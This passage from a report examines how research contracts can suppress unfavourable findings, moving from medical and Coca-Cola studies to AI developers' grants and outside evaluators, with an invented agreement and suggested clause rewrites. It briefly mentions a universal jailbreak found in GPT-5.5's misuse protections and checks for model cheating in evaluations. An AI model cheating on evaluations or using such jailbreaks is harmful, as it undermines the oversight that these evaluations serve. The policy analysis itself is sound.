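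A newer Danish study separates the powers that Kasenda and colleagues had to merge. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the documents for 42 trials approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies could review papers in 30 of the trials and delay them in 21. In 13 trials, the researchers had to comply with the company's comments, which amounts to an approval right. None of the consent documents told patients about the constraints. The study team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so it could not share its detailed data or give in-depth examples.

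### What universities accept, and what happens in a dispute

In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the offices that negotiate trial contracts at 107 of the 122 American medical schools they approached. About 85% of the offices would not approve a clause that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should appear. They disagreed more about letting a sponsor insert its own statistical analyses into a paper. About a quarter would allow this, nearly half would not, and the rest were unsure.

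These answers describe what an office would accept, so they may be more principled than the contracts it signed. The survey also contains a little evidence of actual conflict, since administrators at 17% of the offices reported at least one dispute over control of data or access to it in the previous year. In some of these disputes, researchers may have been asking for more than the contract gave them.

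The best-known dispute was over statistical analyses. In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, helped to test Remune, an experimental AIDS vaccine made by Immune Response. The results were negative. The researchers refused to let the company insert its own analyses, and the company demanded that they not publish and withheld some of the data. They published anyway, and in September 2000 the company began a $7 million legal action. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

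This case is evidence that a company will try to suppress a finding, and that a good clause helps. But the company did not need a veto to withhold the data. A 2002 survey of 108 American medical schools by Kevin Schulman and colleagues suggests that many researchers were exposed to the same tactic. According to Duke Health, the median school reported that only 1% of its agreements guaranteed authors independent access to all the data from multicentre trials. For schools that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%.

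### Coca-Cola's research agreements

*Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examines research contracts themselves rather than protocols, which only summarise them. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that Ruskin co-directs, sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries about their links with Coca-Cola. The 87,013 pages it received contained five research agreements with four universities in the United States and Canada.

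Coca-Cola had said publicly that it had no right to prevent publication of the research it funded. The agreements were mostly consistent with this, at least on the surface. The company could comment on drafts, but researchers could usually reject the comments unless they concerned confidential information. One agreement allowed the company to delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect its proprietary interests or file a patent.

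The termination clauses were more worrying. Under an agreement for a study at the University of South Carolina, Coca-Cola could end the work on 15 days' written notice without giving a reason, and could require the return or destruction of its confidential information. A Louisiana State University agreement went further, requiring the researchers to stop at once and hand over all work in progress if Coca-Cola ended the study early. Until they delivered the final report, they also needed written approval from both parties to publish, though under the same clause the company's approval did not cover the content. A company could combine these powers to stop an unfavourable study without ever refusing permission to publish.

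Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had suppressed unfavourable findings. It seemed to have dropped one programme without telling the researchers why, but nothing connected that decision to unfavourable results. However, they had only five agreements to examine, and some institutions withheld or redacted documents. Steele and colleagues think the worst contracts were the most likely to stay hidden, which is plausible but hard to check.

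In correspondence with the medical journal BMJ (2019), Coca-Cola repeated that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding conditional on results. This fairly describes the publication clauses but not the termination clauses.

The emails show that a professor at the University of Toronto objected to a clause that let Coca-Cola approve or reject any communication mentioning its name, pointing out that this was very restrictive for an "unrestricted grant". Coca-Cola agreed to replace the clause with a promise to consult in good faith. The emails also show that a paper from the South Carolina study described its funding as unrestricted, although the university's director of sponsored awards had written that the study was not.

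Researchers on another Coca-Cola project gave a much more positive account. *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* states that the company required only that the study be global, and had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Quarterly updates covered matters such as recruitment and staff training, and an outside board assessed the research and the sponsor's role. However, Steele and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of emails between Coca-Cola and the study's leaders as evidence that researchers tried to please the company. Both accounts could be true, because researchers can favour a funder without the funder doing anything to influence them.

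### Asking researchers directly

Surveys can detect pressure that does not show up in contracts or papers. In 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of 2,167 life scientists at the American universities that received the most federal health research funding. About a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Of these, 28%, or about one in 20 of all respondents, said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results.

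The survey is probably the most direct evidence that researchers hold back unwelcome findings, but it didn't cover whether a contract clause was the reason. A scientist might withhold a result because it embarrassed a sponsor or contradicted their own earlier paper. Scientists with industry support were somewhat more likely to report delays, and those commercialising their own research were much more likely to. This suggests that the scientists' own financial interests may have mattered more than the sponsor's contract.

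In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published trials on topics such as smoking, diet and sexual health about seven kinds of suppression by funders. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one. The most common, reported by nine, was a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published. Government agencies that were not dedicated research funders accounted for half of the 18 cases, and researchers with only industry funding reported none.

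That zero is weak evidence in industry's favour, because the paper's percentages imply that only about half a dozen respondents had purely industrial or purely charitable funding. The survey also started from published trials, so it could not find any study that a funder had suppressed completely. Its finding about governments is more useful. Many Australian government funding agreements require the funder's approval to publish, and earlier Australian surveys also found suppression.

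### The evidence on AI

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI researchers whether a contract had stopped, delayed or changed a finding, or a study of signed research agreements with AI developers. Existing studies measure funding and industry ties instead.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, but took no position on whether the conflicts were harmful. Such studies can show how much research restrictive contracts might affect, but a paper that acknowledges a company's gift looks much the same as one the company had a right to approve.

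Even the figures on industry funding are probably too low. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) identified many academics who collaborated with technology companies or took their money without declaring it as a competing interest. Some disclosed the funding but stated that they had no competing interests. The paper attributes this to existing norms and a lack of awareness rather than deliberate concealment, and does not measure how common the practice is.

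Four papers offer informed opinions, some from people who know the field well, on how fear of losing access or restrictive terms could hold back outside research, but none estimates how often this happens. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argued that the risk of losing an account may deter many researchers altogether, though it acknowledged that companies often enforced their usage policies laxly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators who work inside a company from pursuing unexpected findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing have already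 arisen in those arrangements.

There is at least one documented case of a company closing an account after unwelcome findings. The illustrator Reid Southen reported that Midjourney banned him from its image generator after he posted examples of it reproducing scenes from well-known films, and banned him again when he opened a new account. He still published the results with Gary Marcus in 2024, though the bans must have made further testing harder. Southen was a paying customer, so the case did not involve a funding contract.

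Outsiders have obtained a few university contracts with AI companies, including OpenAI's agreement with California State University, but these cover the purchase of chatbots. LAist found through public records that the California State University price was about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and another $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year.

The FrontierMath contract and METR's account of what OpenAI could have blocked remain the best evidence on AI research itself. Both concern organisations that, unusually, chose to explain their terms.

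### The case that the clauses do little harm

Some people who depend on AI companies do publish work critical of them. METR has publicly criticised parts of the reasoning and evidence in Anthropic's risk reports, while broadly agreeing that the risk was low. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that current outside access was insufficient for meaningful safety assessments. Apollo was seeking deeper access itself at the time, and it does not seem to have suffered for the criticism. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo, on 16 November.

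Some evidence from medicine also suggests that contract terms may not suppress unfavourable findings. Steele and colleagues looked for cases of Coca-Cola using its powers against an unfavourable study and found none. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 60% of trials with company sponsors were published, the same share as trials with academic sponsors and some industry support. Lawyers also copy clauses from old templates, and a company may never think about a veto it put in a contract ten years ago.

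This is a good argument against assuming that every restricted study is censored, but a weaker argument that the clauses are harmless. Readers can see how many critical papers were published, but not how many were started. Apollo's complaint was also fairly safe, since demanding more access is different from reporting that a particular model is dangerous. METR is too well known for a company to silence quietly.

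The bigger difficulty is self-censorship. When researchers don't submit findings that the company would veto, the veto goes unused, and defenders can cite that record as evidence that the clauses don't suppress findings.

Self-censorship can sometimes be detected, however. In *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer studied American economists after a list of words flagged by the US government was published in early 2025. Compared with other economists in the United States and Britain, those at universities that relied more on federal money cut back on work about gender, race and the environment that used the flagged words. The drop was similar when the team left out papers that acknowledged federal funding. Self-censorship seemed to explain the drop better than grant cancellations did.

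The parallel with AI contracts is imperfect, because a government campaign is public and threatens a whole university, while a publication clause is private and usually affects one project. But the study makes it hard to argue that a funder's power is harmless just because it is rarely used. It also suggests a way to detect self-censorship without relying on anyone to admit it, which is to compare what people wrote before and after the campaign with what less exposed colleagues wrote.

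### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would compare signed agreements between AI developers and public universities with what the researchers later published. It should start from each university's list of awards, because starting from published papers, as McCrabb and colleagues' survey did, would miss projects that produced none.

| Document | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
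| University's list of awards from AI developers | Projects that never led to a paper |
| Signed agreement, gift letter and later amendments | Powers the company held, and any it gave up in negotiation |
| Original proposal | Planned questions or measurements missing from the paper |
| Drafts sent to the company, and its comments | Changes the company asked for |
| Emails about delay or termination | Reasons, if anyone wrote them down |
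| Final paper, thesis or dataset | What readers were eventually told |

Two people would classify each agreement independently, before anyone looked at the results. They would record approval rights separately from review rights, and also record terms on termination without cause, data ownership and deadlines. Other readers, who did not know the funder or the contract terms, would then judge how unfavourable each paper was to the company. Three years of follow-up would probably be enough in AI, where papers appear faster than in medicine.

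Comparing drafts with final papers would be most informative. If a company asked for a failure rate to be removed from a draft and the final paper omitted it, that would be direct evidence that the contract clause had an effect, and even a few such cases would be important. If the researchers removed the failure rate before sending the company the draft, their proposal might still show that they had planned to measure it.

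It is hard to measure whether contract terms suppress unfavourable findings because companies don't assign clauses at random. They are likely to insist on stricter terms for research on unreleased models, where embarrassing results are also likely. Simply comparing projects with and without a clause would therefore confuse the effect of the clause with the effect of the research subject. A better study would compare similar projects funded by the same company at universities with different contract policies, since some universities refuse approval rights that others accept. It could also compare projects from before and after a company changes its standard agreement.

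The study needs a group of researchers who received gifts from the same companies, to separate the effect of the clauses from the effects of how companies select researchers and how researchers lean towards their funders. These researchers were also chosen by the companies and may also want more money, but no contract restricts their papers. If they publish unfavourable findings as often as researchers whose funders have approval rights, the clauses probably matter little. A group of applicants who narrowly missed the same money would help to measure the effect of the money itself. Universities could identify some of the applicants, but only the company would know who came close.

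The study would need many agreements. If 70% of projects without an approval right led to a paper within three years, and 55% of those with one did, researchers would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a ten-point difference, they would need about 360 in each group. Google supported only 56 academic projects in 2025, many of them probably through gifts, and OpenAI's nonprofit reported 14 Superalignment grants in 2024. A study done now would probably be too small to measure how often suppression happens, but it could establish whether it happens at all.

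Getting the documents would be slow but possible. University of Oregon's *Contracts* (2025) shows a June 2025 request for the university's contracts with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, and the university provided records four months later. Axios' *How the University of Texas defers to business interests* (2022) reports that the university refused to release some of its donor agreements, which is a particular problem for a study that needs gift letters. Companies can also ask a university to withhold trade secrets, and public records laws generally do not cover private universities or nonprofit testers. The sample would therefore leave out some of the researchers with the strictest terms.

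Steele and colleagues want journals to require authors to upload the funding agreement as an appendix, which could make most of the requests unnecessary. This would take little effort, but it would cover only research that reached a journal, so funders would also need to publish a list of projects they ended early.

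## Judging and negotiating a whole agreement

A researcher usually receives a complete contract with a signing deadline and has to decide which parts are worth negotiating. Judging each clause separately is a poor way to decide, because a definition elsewhere in the contract can widen a clause that looks harmless into a serious restriction.

### An invented agreement

The agreement below is invented, but most of its terms resemble ones companies have used. A company that makes a study assistant for schools gives a university laboratory $200,000, plus $40,000 in credits and early access to the assistant's next version. The laboratory will test how the assistant answers teenagers who hint at an eating disorder.

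> 1. Payment. The Company will pay $50,000 on signing and $50,000 after each of three progress reports, if it considers the report satisfactory.
> 2. Confidentiality. Confidential Information means all non-public information that the University receives from the Company or develops during the Project, and the terms of this Agreement.
> 3. Publication. The University will send the Company any proposed publication 30 days before submitting it. The Company may comment and may require the removal of Confidential Information.
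> 4. Names. Neither party will use the other's name or trademarks in any publication without written consent.
> 5. Ownership. The University owns the results and grants the Company a free, non-exclusive licence to use them.
> 6. Policies. The University will follow the Company's usage policies, as the Company updates them.
> 7. Early access. The Company may give the University access to unreleased models and may change or end that access at any time.
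> 8. Termination. Either party may end this Agreement on 15 days' notice. The University will then return or destroy all Confidential Information.

No clause lets the company refuse permission to publish, the university owns its results, and the review takes only a month. A busy professor could be pleased with these terms and sign the agreement.

The agreement looks less reassuring when checked against the four questions (who may act, on what grounds, by what date, and what the researcher can do about it). All the clauses do equally poorly on the first, because they give every power to "the Company" without naming an office or role. The table covers the other three questions and ranks the clauses by how far each could suppress an unfavourable result.

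| Rank | Clause | Grounds the company needs | Time limit | What the laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality (2) | None, since almost everything counts | None | Show that the information was already public |
| 2 | Termination (8) | None | 15 days' notice | Keep the money already paid |
| 3 | Names (4) | None | None | Publish without naming the product |
| 4 | Early access (7) | None | Immediate | Test the released version later |
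| 5 | Payment (1) | An unsatisfactory report | None | Rewrite the report |
| 6 | Policies (6) | A new version of the policy | None | Stop using the models |
| 7 | Publication (3) | Any for comments, confidentiality for removals | 30 days | Reject comments but not removals |
| 8 | Ownership (5) | None, but the company may only use the results | None | Publish and reuse its own data |

The confidentiality clause comes first because it can make even the failure rate secret, and the duty of confidentiality has no end date. The termination clause can stop the study before there is anything to publish.

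The clause on names matters more than it may seem. Read literally, it lets the laboratory report that "a commercial study assistant" failed in 4.5% of conversations but not which assistant, so no school could act on the finding. The company might well give permission to name it, but the laboratory would have to ask after the company had seen the result.

The middle of the ranking is arguable. A laboratory that pays a doctoral student from the instalments might rank payment second, because $150,000 of the $200,000 depends on someone finding its reports satisfactory. A team studying jailbreaks would rank the usage policies near the top. Ownership is last only because of this agreement's wording. It would rank much higher if the company owned the results and the university had no licence to reuse them.

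### How mild clauses combine

The publication clause deserves its low rank only if confidential information is defined narrowly. Clause 2 defines it broadly enough to cover the transcripts and the failure rate, so the company could remove both from the paper. The definition also covers the terms of the agreement, so the laboratory couldn't tell readers that the company had a right to remove material, and readers would see no sign in the published paper that anything was missing.

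Termination makes the combination worse. Suppose the laboratory finds nine failures in 200 conversations and includes them in its second progress report on 1 June. It has received $100,000 by then. The company gives notice on 3 June and the agreement ends on 18 June. Even if the laboratory sends a draft paper on 3 June, the company has until 3 July to review it, but the laboratory must destroy its transcripts two weeks earlier. The laboratory also loses the remaining $100,000.

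In this example, the company hasn't refused permission for anything. It could tell a journalist that it has no right to block publication, much as Coca-Cola did about the research it funded, and that would be true of the publication clause.

Nobody at the company needs to plan this. If a manager ended the grant to save money and a lawyer sent a routine request to destroy files, the public would still not learn about the nine failures.

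A laboratory can find such combinations by writing down the worst result the project could plausibly produce and checking which terms would apply to it in a progress report, in a draft, during peer review and after the agreement ends. This might take an hour, much less time than renegotiating a contract after the result exists.

### Replacement wording

The definition is the best place to start because it also determines what the company can remove under clause 3 and what the university must destroy under clause 8. A university lawyer would need to adapt the following wording to the rest of the contract and to local law.

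> Marked Information means information that the Company supplied in writing and marked as confidential, or told the University orally and confirmed in writing as confidential within 14 days. It does not include the University's results, the models' answers to the University's tests or the terms of this Agreement, except for passages that reproduce Marked Information.

The exception would let the company remove hidden instructions that the model repeats in an answer, but not the number of times the model gave bad advice.

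The publication clause then needs a deadline that protects the laboratory if the company doesn't reply.

> The University will send the Company each proposed publication. Within 30 days the Company may comment and may ask the University to remove Marked Information. If the University receives no request in that time, it may publish. Later versions need no further review unless they contain new Marked Information.

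Even a narrow right to remove material can leave a gap in the argument that puzzles readers, so the laboratory also needs permission to mention the gap.

> The University may state in any publication that it removed material at the Company's request, what kind of material it removed, and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

METR has published under a similar right in its work with Anthropic, so a company can't easily call the request unprecedented. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends much the same arrangement for assessors who work inside a company. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and the assessor would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material.

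The wording on names should separate facts from endorsements.

> The University may name the Company as a funder, describe all the support it received and name the Company's products when reporting or discussing its results. Neither party will suggest that the other endorses it.

The termination clause is harder to fix. A promise not to end the grant because of the research findings gives the laboratory very little protection if the company can also end it without giving a reason, since the laboratory would have to prove the company's motive. The clause therefore has to list the permitted reasons for ending the grant.

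> The Company may end this Agreement only if the University commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 30 days, or if the law requires the Company to end it. The Company will give its reasons in writing. The Company may not end this Agreement, withhold payment or withdraw access because of the University's results. If the Agreement ends early, the University may keep its data, complete its analysis and publish.

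A company may reply that it can't commit money for two years, because budgets change. The laboratory could then offer to let the company stop future payments for budgetary reasons, as long as it pays for staff the university has already hired. Paying the whole $200,000 on signing would be simpler, and would also end any argument about whether reports are satisfactory.

The European Union's Code of Practice for large AI models gives the university another argument for keeping the data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. A company with that duty would struggle to justify requiring the university to destroy its own records after 15 days.

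The last clause covers access.

> The Company will keep the models listed in Schedule A available to the University until the University completes the tests in Schedule B, including any repeats that peer reviewers request, or for 24 months, whichever is shorter. If the Company has to withdraw a model for legal or safety reasons, it will explain why and extend the University's deadlines.

This idea comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which suggests that an assessment could run until the assessors have completed agreed tests, with a maximum length so that the company's commitment isn't open-ended. Fixed periods can easily be too short. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they planned two days on site. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier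 versions of their report, and the work took six days. A laboratory would be safer with a contract that provides for extra time than relying on the company's goodwill.

A company is unlikely to accept all six changes for a $200,000 grant. A laboratory that can get only one should choose the change to the definition of confidential information, since that makes the review clause tolerable and lets the laboratory keep its transcripts after termination. The right to name the product would probably come second, since granting it does almost no harm to an honest company.

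### What bargaining has achieved

The best-documented negotiation over an AI developer's terms took place in spring 2026, between Google and the University of California. On 2 April, Warner (2026) told colleagues at UC Irvine that the university system could not accept the terms of two Google.org funding calls, one on AI for science and one on AI in government. Google required applicants to accept the terms when they applied, and had indicated that it would not negotiate them. The university objected to the provisions on indemnification, warranties and waiving legal rights, among others, and was already working with other American universities to explain the problem to Google.

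Google changed the terms of the science call within weeks. UC Irvine could then apply, with a deadline of 1 May, two weeks after the original closing date. Warner did not specify which provisions Google had rewritten, and the announcement covered only the science call. The deadline for the government call had passed on 3 April, so the University of California seems to have missed it.

This is good evidence that a funder may change "non-negotiable" terms when someone important objects. It is weaker evidence that a university could win better publication terms, because Warner's list was about liability. The concession also covered only the first set of terms. The guidance for applicants, *Google.org Impact Challenge*, says that winners must accept additional terms to receive the money and Google Cloud's terms to receive credits. The call already favoured open research, so a dispute over publication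 was never very likely.

The episode also shows that a university's priorities can differ from a researcher's. Warner told applicants to budget for UC Irvine's full federally negotiated overhead rate, 57% of most direct costs, because Google would pay the awards directly and is a for-profit company. If a $200,000 award had to cover overhead at that rate, about $127,000 would remain for the research. A 10% limit like the one in OpenAI's 2026 teen grants would leave $180,000.

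An office that is negotiating hard over overhead and indemnities may not notice that clause 2 makes the results secret. The researcher should give the office a list of the two or three changes the study can't do without.

### Who can bargain

The University of California could bargain with Google because it could turn down the funding. It has ten campuses, a central policy on what it will sign, other funders, and peers with the same complaint. Its professional contracts office also read the terms before anyone applied. UC is the largest public research university system in the United States, so its absence from Google's funding call would have been conspicuous.

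A doctoral student who applies for $1,000 in credits has none of this. The terms are on a web page, there may be nobody to write to, and the company can give the credits to someone else. Independent researchers can't always apply. Google.org, for example, excluded individuals without an organisation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes, based on earlier studies, a field concentrated in well-resourced places, in which developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers from the Global South are underrepresented. These researchers may have the most to gain from better standard terms, because they can't negotiate their own.

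One option for an applicant with little leverage is to join a larger applicant. Google.org allowed joint applications in which one organisation received the money and passed some of it on to partners, as long as all of them complied with the funding agreement. A small nonprofit that lets a large university apply benefits from the university's lawyers. It is also bound by whatever terms they accept, so it should see the agreement before the university signs.

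The laboratory could also refuse part of the support. In the invented agreement, it would learn most of the company's legitimate secrets through early access. It could take the $200,000 and the credits, test only released versions of the assistant, and argue that the company no longer needs a broad confidentiality clause. The laboratory would then be unable to warn schools before the launch, a real loss for a study of teenagers' safety. For many other projects, it would be sensible to give up early access in return for a narrower clause.

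Assessors may gain leverage as laws begin to require their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. A company that has to hire an assessor needs to offer terms that a credible one will sign. It could instead look for a less demanding assessor, though published standards are supposed to make that harder.

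### Published standards for outside assessors

Both AI developers and the people who assess them have written guidance on outside assessments. A laboratory can use this guidance in a negotiation if it covers the freedom to publish, payment and the withdrawal of support.

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio among the forum's founding members. It also reports that the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest AI models, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

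SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it states in every public report whether the developer paid. It decides its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but may not remove results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio also indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

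AEF-1 is weaker on withdrawal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot address a company's control over future access. An assessor may fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report, and no checklist completed for the current assessment would reveal that fear.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asking companies to limit the scope of NDAs and let assessors publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Assessors would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue even if their conclusions were unflattering. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton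 and the chief executives of several assessment organisations, but it does not bind any company.

The developers' own documents cover much less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains how outsiders can replicate a company's tests, review its methods or attack its safeguards. The Forum expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary". The report leaves funding models and rules for sharing findings to future work, and doesn't cover an assessor's right to publish or protection against losing access. The Forum presents it as a description of its members' emerging practices, not as a standard.

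OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from May, is a useful guide to what a good report should contain, including exactly which system the assessors tested, how much computing they used and how they checked for cheating by the model. It does not cover publication rights, payment or withdrawal. Some companies promised in September to give outside assessors employee-like access and have since published principles for outside assessments. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the promises but warned that they may achieve little if assessors get too little access or too few resources.

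The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the strongest limits on publication delays of these documents. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so in 2025. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers models already on the market that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith, whether through legal action or technical means such as closing an account. Their disclosure rules may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding whose publication would increase the danger.

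That protection is less complete before a model's release. Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", but the AI Office is still working out what independence should involve. The European Commission sought experts in June for a workshop on that question (*Call for participants*, 2026), and the AI Office has reported on the discussion in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

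| Document | Publication | Payment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Company can't hide unfavourable findings | Never depends on results | Future access remains a pressure |
| AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 letter | Time-limited redaction on listed grounds | Never depends on findings | No retaliation, secure funding |
| Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report | Not covered | Left to later work | Not covered |
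| OpenAI's May 2026 playbook | Contents of reports only | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU Code, for released models | Delay of up to 30 business days in most cases | Free access to models | No retaliation |

The invented agreement would be compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook, because neither covers its important clauses. It would conflict with AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it if the company removed the 4.5% figure for being embarrassing, and possibly also because the company decides which progress reports deserve payment. The EU Code would protect the laboratory's tests of the released assistant if the company had signed the code, the model fell within its scope and the laboratory qualified as an independent evaluator. An ordinary study assistant might well be too minor to fall within that scope.

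A laboratory can still quote the stronger documents in a negotiation. A company that has signed the EU Code has already accepted a limit on delay in one setting, and would have to justify offering a university worse terms in another.

### Routing the money through an intermediary

A researcher who can't get good terms from a company can look for funding through an intermediary. Companies pay into a fund, another body chooses the projects, and the researcher signs a contract with that body. A company that dislikes a paper then can't refuse to renew the researcher's grant. If four companies contribute equally, one could still withdraw its quarter of the fund in response to a paper, but that would hurt every grantee and attract attention.

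How well this works depends largely on who runs the fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with charitable donors through the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023, with more than $10 million in initial commitments. Its first administrator was a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute. The advisory committee was to include both independent experts and experts from AI companies, so the donors had some influence over which research the fund supported. The announcement left open whether donors could see results early or delay their publication.

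The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, alongside public and charitable funders. Because the institute runs the programme, it is harder for a company donor to insert its own publication clause than it would be in a direct grant.

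That doesn't guarantee good terms. An intermediary can pass on a donor's conditions, as the Cooperative AI Foundation does with Google.org's rules on open licences. Governments would also prefer that some results go unpublished, as McCrabb and colleagues' survey of health researchers showed.

The institute itself relies on developers for early access to models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has still published unwelcome findings. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's protections against misuse in cyberattacks, a result OpenAI cites in its playbook.

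Applicants to either fund should ask for the grant agreement and for a written answer on whether donors receive progress reports, drafts or data before publication. The answer may differ between donors to the same fund. If donors receive drafts, the researcher needs the same review deadline and limits on what can be removed as in a direct contract.

An intermediary can replace a company's $200,000, but only the company can provide an unreleased model, and it will attach its own NDA. In the invented agreement, a fund would resolve the problems with the payment clause and much of the termination clause, but the clauses on confidentiality, policies and early access could all return in a separate access contract.

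Several proposals would make such funds larger or more formal. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the first instalment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a new independent body to accredit and fund assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. This seems right, because companies can safely provide the money as long as someone else picks the assessors and sets their terms. The AI Assessment Fund would be the quickest to start, but it would leave the industry's own forum closest to controlling the money.

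### What a funded paper should disclose

A reader can't judge these arrangements without knowing about them, and the usual sentence thanking a company "for its support" reveals very little. A better statement for the invented study, assuming that the company had accepted the replacement wording, might read:

> The company that makes the assistant paid the university $200,000 and provided $40,000 in credits and eight weeks of access to the new version before its release. The company could comment on this paper for 30 days and ask for the removal of information it had marked confidential. It asked to remove one passage from its safety rules, and the removal does not affect the conclusions. It could not block publication or end the grant because of the results. The authors designed the tests, and the university owns the data. One author worked for the company until 2024. The agreement is in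 the appendix.

The statement takes about 100 words and covers the money, the support in kind, the company's powers and how it used them, and the authors' own ties. The sentence about the removal is particularly useful, because a reader who knows only that the company had a review right can't tell whether it removed a trade secret or half the results. If the company made no request, the statement should include that too.

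Disclosures of personal ties need to specify a time period. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist covers assessment staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left one of those companies last month or is waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman points to an assessment of Anthropic by METR in which one assessor was discussing a job with the company while the checklist answer was "No". Bak-Coleman's link leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks, though the checklist answer alone would not have revealed them.

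The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Funded papers on AI could reasonably use the same period and also count pending job offers.

Ties to competitors matter for the same reason. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman observes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Disclosure is probably enough in a case like this, but a rival that could direct an assessor's work would be a much more serious problem.

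A paper should also describe the limits of the research. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that the circumstances of an evaluation, including conflicts of interest, shape its results, so reports should describe them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating a test's purpose and the kind of user it represents. For the study assistant, the paper should state which version the laboratory tested, through which service and on what dates, and what data or access it requested and didn't get. If the company withdrew early access after six weeks instead of eight, the paper should list the tests the laboratory had to drop.

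Some contracts forbid part of this disclosure. A researcher who can't publish the agreement, or even describe the review right, can usually still write that confidentiality terms prevent a full description of the funding. METR's table of missing evidence goes further than such a statement. A reader who finds neither a description nor a warning can email the corresponding author to ask whether the funder could have stopped or changed the paper and whether it asked for anything to be removed, and an author who is free to answer can do so in one reply.
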